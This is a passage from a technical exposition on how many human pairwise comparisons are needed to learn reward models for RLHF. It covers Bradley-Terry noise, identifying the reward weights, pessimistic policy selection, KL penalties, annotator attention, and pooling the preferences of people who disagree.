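Any non-negative weights that add up to 1 rank all of these same pairs correctly, so a model that has learned nothing about the weights would score 100 per cent on held-out pairs of this kind. A developer could come close to this situation by pairing replies from a strong language model with replies from a much weaker one. The strong model's replies would tend to be better on every feature, so the developer would learn little from people's choices about how they trade one feature against another.

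### How noise can reveal the weights

In a pair with feature difference (0.4, 0.6), b again wins on both features, so a noise-free person picks b whatever the weights are. A Bradley-Terry person with weights (1, 0) has a margin of 0.4 and picks b with probability 0.599. With weights (0, 1), the margin is 0.6 and the probability is 0.646. The share of votes for b now depends on the weights, so we can recover them from enough votes. Ge and colleagues explain that a highly structured assumption about noise adds information to each answer.

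It takes a lot of votes, though. The two probabilities differ by 0.047, while a single vote has a standard deviation of about 0.49 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. To separate the two cases with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, an experimenter needs about

(1.645 × (0.49 + 0.48)/0.047)² ≈ 1,150 votes.

For a 1 per cent chance of error the number is about 2,300.

That only distinguishes the two extremes. If the true weights are near (0.5, 0.5), estimating the first weight to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 160,000 votes on this pair. A pair with difference (1, −1), which trades all of one feature for all of the other, would need about 1,500. The same change in the weights moves its margin ten times as far, and the number of votes needed falls with the square of that factor.

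Inferences from the vote share are also only as reliable as the assumed answer model. If a person with weights (1, 0) judges with a third less noise than the standard model assumes, the effective margin rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the person picks b with probability 0.646. The fitted weights would then be (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and more votes would increase confidence in the wrong answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* warns that many other kinds of noise do not reveal strength of preference in the same way.

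### Getting the margins right on the compared pairs

The theorem by Zhu and colleagues avoids the impossibility result because it assumes Bradley-Terry answers and measures error only in the directions that the data cover. Write Δ for the feature difference of a pair and Σ for the average of ΔΔᵀ over the n training pairs, a matrix that records how much the compared options differ in each direction. If ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true weights w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

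√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C·√((m + log(1/δ))/n).

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the margin over the training pairs. The theorem therefore bounds the reward model's typical error in estimating *how much* better one option is than the other, on pairs like those in the data. Reducing this error to ε takes on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, rather than twice as many as in noise-free prediction.

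The constant C depends on how large the margins can be. The full statement multiplies n by γ², where γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest margin the assumptions allow. If margins cannot exceed 1, γ is about 0.2. If they can reach 5, γ is about 0.0067, and the number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows almost 900-fold. At a margin of 5, people agree more than 99 per cent of the time, so the vote share hardly changes when the margin does. The proof treats every pair as if it had the largest margin, which makes the guarantee very pessimistic for a dataset with mostly moderate margins.

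The bound also does not limit error in directions that the data miss. If every comparison has the difference (0.2, −0.1), the data-weighted distance between the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1) is zero, so an estimate can be wrong and still have zero error by this measure. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would rule out the second set, but Zhu and colleagues require them to add up to zero, and a developer may not know any such constraint.

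### From margins to weights

To bound the ordinary distance between ŵ and w, the learner needs pairs that differ in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, written λ_min, measures this. It is the average squared length of the feature differences along the direction in which they vary least. For any error vector v, vᵀΣv is at least λ_min times the squared length of v. Dividing through gives the step that Ge and colleagues take from the data-weighted bound to an ordinary one:

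‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C·√((m + log(1/δ))/(λ_min n)).

The number of comparisons needed for a distance of ε is then of order (m + log(1/δ))/(λ_min ε²). If every pair in the data has the difference (0.2, −0.1), λ_min is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. If half the pairs have that difference and the other half have (0.1, 0.2), λ_min is 0.025, and the guarantee requires 40 times as many comparisons as it would at λ_min = 1. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, λ_min approaches 1/6 as the sample grows, regardless of the number of features.

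The positive result can coexist with Theorem 8 because the eigenvalue in this condition depends only on the pairs, while the information in the answers also depends on the noise. Suppose that half the pairs have the difference (0.4, 0.6) and half (0.6, 0.4). Option b wins on both features every time, so noise-free answers contain no information about the weights. But λ_min is 0.02, which is small but positive, so Bradley-Terry answers identify the weights given enough data.

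A positive λ_min is sufficient to determine the weights, but not always necessary. The pair (0.4, 0.6) on its own gives λ_min = 0, yet its vote share determines the weights because the weights add up to 1, leaving only one unknown. The data only need to cover the directions in which the weights could still differ.

The condition is hard to meet for large language models. When there are fewer comparisons than features, some direction has no data and λ_min is exactly zero. Even with more comparisons, λ_min may be tiny because the features of meaningful prompts and replies usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, as Zhu and colleagues note. A developer could add pairs that vary along the poorly covered directions, but the weight on a direction may not matter if no realistic reply varies along it.

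When the reward isn't linear, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes a term that stays above zero however much data is collected. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term under further assumptions. It replaces feature differences with differences between the two rewards' gradients with respect to the parameters, and it requires the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be positive. Many neural networks cannot satisfy this, because scaling up one set of weights and scaling down another can leave every output unchanged, which makes the smallest eigenvalue zero. Recovering the parameters is the wrong target for these networks, since many different settings give the same reward model.

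### Choosing a good policy

A developer who trains a policy on the reward model may care about how much true utility the policy loses compared with the best one, rather than about error in the weights or on the average pair. Zhu and colleagues define this loss for a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring option, and construct a four-option example in which maximum likelihood fails.

Two features matter in the example, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A third feature is 0 for all four options and lets the weights add up to zero. The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, and one comparison of option 2 with option 3. Option 3 is truly better than option 2 by a margin of 1, but a person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model picks option 2 with probability 0.27. If that happens, the only evidence about the first weight favors the wrong sign. Maximum likelihood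 would then increase this weight without bound, but Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector, which stops it at about 1.36. The scores below are for large n, when the learned second weight is close to its true value.

| Option | First two features | True utility | Maximum-likelihood score after the unlucky answer | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
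| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The maximum-likelihood policy chooses option 1 and loses 1.0 compared with option 4. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 don't help, because they don't affect the first weight. The average loss therefore stays near 0.27 as n grows, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The reward model still looks excellent by the earlier standards. With a million comparisons, it ranks 999,999 of the training pairs correctly, and its average error in the margin is close to zero.

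The remedy is a *pessimistic* estimate. The algorithm forms the set of all weights within the proven error bound of the maximum-likelihood weights, measured by the data-weighted distance. This set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, the data fix the second weight near 0.1 but allow the first to be anything from about −1.46 to 1.36. Options 1 and 2 might be very bad, so the algorithm chooses option 4.

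The data include no comparisons with option 4. But options 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, as do options 1 and 2, so the many comparisons of options 1 and 2 measure exactly what the choice between options 3 and 4 depends on.

The general guarantee has the same logic. With high probability, the pessimistic policy loses at most about

C·Λ·√((m + log(1/δ))/n),

where Λ measures how poorly the data cover the average features of the best policy, relative to a reference point that the developer can choose. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference point. They also prove that, when coverage is limited in this way, no method can improve on the order Λ√(m/n) in the worst case. A loss of at most ε therefore takes on the order of Λ²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons.

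This can be far fewer comparisons than recovering the weights requires. In the four-option example, Λ stays close to 1, while the smallest eigenvalue for the first two features is 1/n, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues ran the example 100 times at each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500 comparisons. The maximum-likelihood weights converged in the data-weighted distance, but the policy based on them did not improve. The loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero.

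### Whether the usual penalty is pessimistic enough

Developers of language models usually train on the plain maximum-likelihood reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, rather than computing a pessimistic estimate. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a theoretical rationale for such penalties, which keep the policy close to the outputs the data cover.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, go further and prove that the plain estimate is enough with this penalty. If the data cover the best penalised policy, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons, rather than 1/ε². The penalty makes this possible in two ways. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy never makes any output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it originally was, so it cannot put all its probability on one overrated output.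 The penalised objective is also curved around its optimum so that a small error in the reward causes a loss of roughly the square of that error.

When the learner gathers answers as it goes, the guarantee weakens quickly as β shrinks, because the bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The target is also the penalised objective, so a policy can be close to optimal by this measure and still fall well short of the highest true utility.

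Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, also count that shortfall. For linear rewards, they find a loss of order √(m/n) multiplied by a coverage factor of about 1/√λ_min, plus a loss from the penalty itself. The penalty's loss does not shrink with more comparisons, and it can be as high as β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truly best policy and the original one. If the best policy always gives a reply to which the original assigned a probability of 1 per cent, that maximum is 0.46 at β = 0.1, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. They also conclude that poor coverage remains a problem under the penalty, whereas pessimism mitigates it.

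The four-option example supports them. Suppose the original policy chooses each option with equal probability and β is 1. After the unlucky answer, the penalised policy still gives the two worst options a combined probability of about 80 per cent. Its average true utility is −0.74, worse than the original policy's −0.45. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because with a penalty even the best policy gives every option some probability. The data therefore also have to cover the difference between options 2 and 3, but they include only one comparison of those two.

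The penalty substitutes for pessimism when the original policy seldom produces options that the data cover poorly. Collecting comparisons on the original policy's own outputs brings developers closer to this condition than reusing a dataset from elsewhere.

### Turning comparisons into rewards during training

A developer can ask for comparisons only when the policy's training needs them, instead of fixing the dataset in advance. Wang, Liu and Jin use this idea in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) to reduce learning from comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm sees a numerical reward for everything it tries.

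Their method places an interface between an existing algorithm and the person. The interface records one example of behaviour as a fixed reference and keeps a set of plausible reward functions. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new piece of behaviour, the interface checks how much these functions differ in the value they give it relative to the reference. If they differ little, the interface returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks for repeated comparisons of the new behaviour with the reference and converts the share that favour the new behaviour into a difference in reward. It then passes this difference to the algorithm and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

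The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is of order

d²/(α² g²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the reward class and is roughly m for linear rewards, α is the smallest slope of the answer model, and g is the size of the reward errors that the algorithm can tolerate. The formula does not include the number of training samples, so an algorithm that practises for longer doesn't automatically require more human effort.

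The human effort can still be large. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Wang, Liu and Jin obtain bounds of about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is SA/(α²H) comparisons per episode. A logistic answer model has a slope of at most 1/4, so α is at most 1/4. By this ratio, a small task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps needs at least 64 comparisons per episode. The conclusion that comparisons add little difficulty applies to interaction with the environment and the design of algorithms. In a simulator, where running an episode costs much less than paying a person to compare, comparisons would account for most of the cost.

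The reduction also requires a known answer model with a slope that stays above zero. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to determine. For example, suppose that answers are noise-free, and that one action always leads to a middling outcome while another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. Comparing outcomes shows that the middling one ranks between the other two, but not whether it is worth more or less than their average. The choice of action depends on this, so even predicting every comparison correctly would not determine the best policy.

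### Matching the target to the use

The table gives the order of the number of comparisons for each target, with ε as the tolerated error in that target's own units.

| Target | What ε measures | Comparisons | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Share of new pairs misranked | (m + log(1/δ))/ε | Noise-free answers |
| Margins | Typical error in the margin on the compared pairs | (m + log(1/δ))/ε² | Bradley-Terry answers, limited margins |
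| Weights | Distance from the true weights | (m + log(1/δ))/(λ_min ε²) | As for margins, and differences in every direction |
| Policy | True utility lost | Λ²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² | As for margins, a pessimistic estimate and coverage of the best policy |

Prediction suits a system that ranks options much like the ones it learned from, such as a recommender that orders the films in an existing catalogue. The developer can test predictions directly on held-out pairs, although with noisy judges the test measures agreement with their answers rather than with their true utility. Predictive accuracy is a weak basis for training a policy, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and the few pairs the model misranks may determine which policy results.

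Accurate margins matter when a system weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, or when it averages different people's utilities. The guarantee still covers only options that differ in the same ways as the training pairs. It doesn't apply if a company collects comparisons of short replies and then uses the reward model on long ones.

Recovering the weights is the hardest target, and it is worth the effort when people will read the weights or use them in a new setting. The heart transplant study is an example of both. Correct weights remain correct when the available options change. For tasks with several steps, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur in the training environment, but leave it arbitrary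 for steps that cannot. If a robot moves to a building where those steps become possible, the comparisons do not determine their rewards.

For a chatbot or a robot that will act on the reward model in the setting where people judged it, the natural target is the policy's loss. The developer then needs to know only that something else is better than the worst options, not how bad they are. But the coverage factor depends on what the best policy would do, which the developer doesn't know when choosing the pairs to compare.

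## Choosing a model of how people answer

About a hundred comparisons can be enough to predict choices between options with two features if the answers are noise-free. Real answers are noisy, and every guarantee for them depends on an assumption about the noise. A weak assumption, such as that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, is probably true but only lets the learner predict which option is better. A strong assumption, such as the Bradley-Terry model, also lets the learner estimate how much better it is and how much each feature matters. But if people don't answer in the assumed way, the results can stay wrong no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

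### Why near-ties defeat prediction

Ge and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that linear utility functions are not efficiently learnable for prediction if the answer model F is continuous at zero. This means that the probability of picking the better option approaches one half without a jump as the difference in utility between the options shrinks. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both have this property.

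The proof exploits the requirement that the guarantee hold for every distribution of pairs:

1. Take a pair with feature difference (s, −s), where s is small, and let every comparison in the data concern this pair.
2. If the true weights are (1, 0), the margin is s and option b is better. If they are (0, 1), the margin is −s and option a is better. A learner that picks the wrong one has an error of 100 per cent, because no other pair exists.
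3. Because F is continuous, a small enough s brings the probability of a correct answer down to 1/2 + t, for any t above zero.
4. After n answers, the better option leads by about t in its share of the votes, while chance moves that share by about 1/(2√n). The majority becomes reliable only when n is of order 1/t².

Ge and colleagues set t to exp(−1/ε), which makes the number of comparisons exponential in 1/ε. In their proof they give that number as order 1/t, but it should be 1/t², which makes their result stronger. For an error of 10 per cent (ε = 0.1), t is 0.000045 and 1/t² is about 490 million. They also don't state that the pair must involve a trade-off. Without one, the ranking would follow from the weights being non-negative, and no comparisons would be needed.

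However, the argument doesn't depend on any relation between t and ε, so it proves more than the theorem claims. It shows that no finite number of comparisons meets the guarantee for every distribution, because for any number of comparisons, some pair is so close that the majority of that many answers is little better than a coin toss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 95 per cent confidence in the majority requires about 108,000 answers at a margin of 0.01 and about 10.8 million at 0.001.

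Noise alone does not cause the problem. If a judge picks the worse option 20 per cent of the time, however close the pair, F jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. Ge and colleagues describe this *random classification noise* as the easiest kind to learn from, but it describes people poorly, because they are less consistent on hard pairs than on easy ones.

### Whether near-ties matter

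Choosing the worse of two options loses only the difference in value between them. If that difference is 0.001, few developers would pay for ten million answers to avoid the mistake. But prediction error gives this mistake the same weight as ranking a dangerous reply above a helpful one.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, use a more forgiving standard. They call a ranking ε-accurate if it reverses only items whose utilities differ by less than ε. They assume that the noise on each item has variance at most V and is log-concave, a class that includes the bell curve and the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry model. Of two items at least ε apart, the better one then wins with probability at least

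1/2 + 1/2 × min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

This gives a lower bound on t. For Gumbel noise and items 0.1 apart, the formula guarantees that the better one wins at least 51.6 per cent of the time, and the exact Bradley-Terry figure is 52.5 per cent. The learner needs at most on the order of V/ε² observations, up to logarithmic factors, and has to know V but not the shape of the noise. Alovisetti and colleagues rank a fixed list of items and observe a full ranking each time, so their count doesn't apply directly to utility functions over features, although a full ranking of two items is the same as a comparison.

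Near-ties are therefore usually harmless if a developer cares about lost utility rather than the number of misranked pairs. But a system that makes the same close decision millions of times can accumulate a large loss. People may also split evenly on a pair because they have overlooked a large difference, in which case the wrong choice loses a lot of utility.

### Limiting the share of near-ties

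Theorem 4 of Ge and colleagues keeps the strict count of misranked pairs and restricts the distribution of pairs instead. It relies on the *Tsybakov noise condition*, under which the share of pairs that people misjudge with probability 1/2 − t or more is at most

A·t^k

for some constants A and k above zero and every t up to 1/2. Near-ties may occur, but closer ones must be rarer. For example, suppose that margins are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. People then split between 49 and 51 per cent on about 4 per cent of pairs, and between 49.9 and 50.1 on about 0.4 per cent. The condition holds with k = 1.

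The theorem also requires the features to be well spread. Along any three directions, their density must be at least some positive constant near the centre and at most U everywhere, and extreme values must be exponentially rare. The spread must be equal in all directions. Under these conditions, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues learns to predict with error ε without knowing F. The number of comparisons it needs is polynomial in m/ε, with an exponent of order 1 + 1/k.

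Ge and colleagues derive the Tsybakov condition from the spread of the features and the shape of F, but both steps of their derivation need to be fixed.

The first step is to show that small margins are rare. The margin depends on a pair's position along a single direction, so pairs with a margin below h lie in a thin slab. Ge and colleagues bound the slab's probability by adding the probability of a small cube, which is at most 8Uh³, to the probability of falling outside the cube in the other two directions. But almost everything falls outside a tiny cube, so their bound on the second part rises above 1 as h approaches zero, which makes the total useless. A box that is thin only in the direction of the margin works. Suppose values beyond K have probability at most exp(1 − K/ℓ), and the box's other two sides extend to K = ℓ(1 + log(1/h)). The box then has probability at most 8UhK², and the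 part of the slab outside it has probability at most 2h. Both shrink to zero almost in proportion to h. A vector of m weights that add up to 1 can have a length as small as 1/√m, which multiplies the bound by at most √m.

The second step is to show that nearly even answers imply small margins, which requires an upper limit on the margin's size. Proposition 5 gives a lower limit instead. It correctly states that the inverse of the logistic function, ln(x/(1 − x)), lies below the line 4x − 2 for x up to 1/2, but at x = 1/2 − t this means that the margin is *at least* 4t in size. The exact size is ln((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)), which is at most 4.4t for t up to 1/4. Larger values of t cause no difficulty, since a large enough A covers them. Proposition 6 has the same error for the Thurstone model, where the corresponding upper limit is 2.7t if the difference between the two impressions has a standard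 deviation of 1.

With these repairs the theorem holds for any k below 1. It shows that ordinary noise doesn't rule out efficient prediction, but it can't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect, because the exponent contains an unspecified constant. With 50 features and an error of 5 per cent, m/ε is 1,000, so an exponent of 2 gives a million comparisons and an exponent of 4 gives a trillion. The spread condition is also doubtful for language models, because features concentrated near a lower-dimensional surface have an enormous density in some directions, which makes U too large for the bound to be useful.

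### What a known answer curve adds

Developers can obtain margins as well as predictions if they know the shape of F. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues bounds the error in the margins for Bradley-Terry answers. In Theorem 7, Ge and colleagues extend the bound to any F for which some γ above zero satisfies

F′(z)² − F″(z)·F(z) ≥ γ for all z.

Dividing the left-hand side by F(z)² gives the curvature of −log F, the loss that maximum likelihood minimises. The data determine the minimum more precisely where this loss curves sharply, because where it is almost flat, very different margins fit the answers about equally well.

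Read literally, the condition excludes the Bradley-Terry model. For the logistic function, the left-hand side equals F³(1 − F), which approaches zero for large margins of either sign, so no γ satisfies the condition for all z. The theorem still holds if the condition only has to hold for margins that can occur. Under Ge and colleagues' scaling, margins stay between −1 and 1, where the expression is at least 0.014.

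If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature of the loss at a given margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. One answer carries the same amount of information about the margin, so estimating a margin with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100/(p(1 − p)) answers.

| Margin | Probability of picking the better option | Curvature | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
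|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

Lopsided pairs thus provide little information about how much better one option is. At a margin of 10, a developer would need about 22,000 answers on average to see one vote for the worse option, and only the frequency of such votes distinguishes a margin of 10 from one of 12. Ranking the same pair takes one answer. Near-ties are the hardest pairs to rank but the best for measuring a margin. Raising the margin from 1 to 5 multiplies the answers needed to measure it by about 30, while the worst-case bound by Zhu and colleagues grows almost 900-fold.

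### When the answer curve is unknown

A developer may assume that people's answers depend only on the margin between two responses' rewards, but not know the curve that relates this margin to the probability of each answer. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that this assumption can be enough to train a policy.

Suppose people choose reply B over reply A 60 per cent of the time, and reply C over reply B 60 per cent of the time. Equal vote shares mean equal margins whatever the curve, so call both margins d. The margin of C over A is then 2d, and the vote share on that pair gives the height of the curve at 2d. Longer chains of replies give it at 3d, 4d and so on. Kallus proves that comparisons among at least three replies per prompt, if they are varied enough, determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one overall scale. Any change to the margins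 other than rescaling would stop them from adding up along a chain.

With a fixed β, the unknown scale of the rewards would change the trained policy. Kallus instead fixes how far the policy may move from the original one, so multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

This flexibility makes the fit harder. Kallus proposes three methods. One fits the curve and the policy together and converges to the best policy, but the proof gives no convergence rate, and the loss can be rough and hard to minimise. The other two have proven rates. All three assume that every pair and every person share one curve, which is the assumption that evidence about people most often contradicts.

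### When comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time. If they prefer A to C by only 2 to 1, no set of scores reproduces all three results. Pukdee and colleagues state the general condition that the odds of one option over another must equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one attached to each option.

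Pukdee and colleagues connect this condition to how a dataset is made. If the chosen and rejected replies to each prompt are independent draws from two distributions, the model fits exactly, and a reply's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. A developer could arrange this by taking chosen replies from a strong language model and rejected ones from a weak model. The fit would be perfect, but the score would measure how much more often the strong model produces a reply, which need not match anyone's utility. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the scores mean what the developer wants. Independence is sufficient for an exact fit but not necessary. Pukdee and colleagues still treat strong violations of independence as a warning sign, for instance when someone creates the chosen reply by editing the rejected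 one.

When the data don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood with unlimited data returns the version of the model whose answer probabilities are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on the selection of pairs as well as on people's preferences. In the example with three votes of 2 to 1, people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 67 per cent of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the model predicts about 61 per cent for the first two pairs and 72 per cent for A over C. If the developer never compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts 80 per cent for A over C.

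To test the result, Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items in two settings. In the first, the answers followed a Bradley-Terry model. In the second, the researchers changed the probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model fit them exactly, but kept the closest one the same.

| Comparisons | Error in scores, model fits | Error in scores, model doesn't fit | Error in probabilities, model fits | Error in probabilities, model doesn't fit |
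|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approach the same target at about the same speed whether or not the model fits, but the predicted probabilities stay much further from the truth when it doesn't. The error in those probabilities was still falling at the largest sample, so the table gives only an upper limit on the error that more comparisons wouldn't remove. The researchers chose how strongly to violate the model, and violations in real data may be smaller or larger.

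### Differences that people overlook

A 50–50 vote may mean that two replies are equally good or that people can't see which is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds is

bias + attention × margin,

where the bias might be a liking for long replies, and attention measures how much of the true difference gets through to the answer. The margin here is the one that careful evaluation would reveal. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no bias, the Bradley-Terry model still fits and only the scale changes. If attention varies, the fit can reverse a ranking.

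In Xing's example, A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. With attention levels of the following size, every majority favours the better reply:

| Pair | True margin | Attention | Share choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the replies by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 in total and B wins 128, so the fit puts B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A. B wins more often because its advantage over C is obvious, while A's larger advantage over C is hard to see. Collecting more comparisons makes the fit more certain to rank B first, even though A is better.

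A more complex reward model wouldn't solve this, because answers reveal only the sum of the bias and the attended margin. Xing proves that any set of utilities can explain any answers if the biases are free to vary from pair to pair. Even when the attention level is known and there is no bias, finding which of two replies is better with an error probability of at most α takes at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (attention × margin)²

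answers. A tenth of the attention raises this minimum a hundredfold. For a margin of 1, an attention of 0.1 and an error of 5 per cent, it is 324. This is the difficulty in Theorem 2 again, except that the wrong choice now costs a full unit of utility. Paying for more attention can be a better use of the budget than paying for more answers, which fits the gains that Liu and colleagues saw from better-equipped annotators.

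Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous language models. Xing left out ties and rarely compared pairs of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The cyclic part of the log-odds, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2 per cent of their total variation. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and would produce 4.2 per cent or more less than one time in a hundred. The misfit is real but small, at an estimated 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise.

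These votes come from many voters and many prompts, and combining them can also create cycles. Xing doesn't attribute the misfit to attention. A small misfit also doesn't prove that the utilities are accurate. If everyone adds the same bonus for long replies, the odds still multiply as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and the model includes the bonus in its scores.

### Pooling people who disagree

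Most reward models treat answers from different people as if they came from one noisy judge. Suppose instead that 100 people each answer without noise, and that 60 rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, 28 rank them B, C, A, and 12 rank them C, B, A. Then 60 per cent choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 88 per cent choose B over C. These are the same vote shares as in Xing's example, so the fit again puts B first.

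This time that may be right. If each person's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, B has an average utility of 0.64 and A has 0.60. But if the 60 people who prefer A value B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.40 and A is clearly better. Nobody's answers change, because each person's ranking stays the same. The same three vote shares could come from a hidden difference, a sensible compromise or a majority that strongly prefers A to B, and the right policy differs between these cases.

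A developer who fits a single Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from a mixed population implicitly adopts a voting rule, whether or not anyone has judged it fair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies this rule as the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. The rule favours replies that many people find acceptable over replies that fewer people strongly support.

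*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result, which it credits to Qin and colleagues, that pairwise answers alone, however many, cannot identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed population, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. In the example, full rankings would reveal the three groups immediately. Several linked comparisons from the same person can provide similar information if the dataset records who gave each answer.

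Even if each individual follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, average utility may be out of reach. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, who measure the loss by *distortion*: the average utility of the best fixed way of choosing replies, divided by that of the learned one. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let c be the factor that multiplies each margin in the logistic formula, so that a larger c means steadier judges. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, when each person answers one comparison, is

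(c/2) × (e^c + 1)/(e^c − 1).

The worst-case ratio of achievable utility to the learned policy's utility is 1.08 for c = 1, 2.5 for c = 5 and 5.0 for c = 10, where a higher c means steadier answers. At c = 10, the learned policy may therefore deliver only a fifth of the achievable utility, and asking more people doesn't help. Steadier answers make the problem worse because they contain less information about how strongly each person feels.

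The limit applies when the developer knows nothing useful about the people. If the users in each known group share a favourite reply, a policy that responds to group membership can bring the distortion within those groups close to 1. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that needs one comparison per person. The number of people required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. They tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

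### Conflicting priorities within one person

A person may also judge an automated decision rule by several priorities without a fixed way to trade them off, a case Flanigan and Si (2026) model in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their example, someone forced to choose between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their mother may answer almost arbitrarily. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the resulting 50–50 pattern would look the same as indifference between two unimportant objects.

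Some priorities can't appear in a single comparison. For example, someone may want a kidney allocation rule that doesn't disadvantage any group overall. Whether patient A or patient B should come first then depends on who receives the other kidneys, information that the comparison doesn't include. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases can't even reveal that the most extreme priorities of this kind exist. The heart transplant study's comparisons of whole allocation systems avoid much of this problem.

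In simulations of people with conflicting priorities, Flanigan and Si found that accepting "too close to call" as an answer, as the heart study did, can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. This answer helps because it places the pair near the boundary between the two choices, which a forced choice doesn't do. When the simulated people had to choose and resolved their conflicts in ways that didn't match the learner's assumptions, accuracy fell sharply by some measures and only modestly by others. It is less certain whether real people report indecision as reliably as simulated ones.

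### How consistently people answer

Measured agreement varies with the task and with how ties are treated. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts gave the same answer 71.4 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the figure was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80 per cent on 300 pairs of chatbot replies, above the 60 to 75 per cent it gives for comparison.

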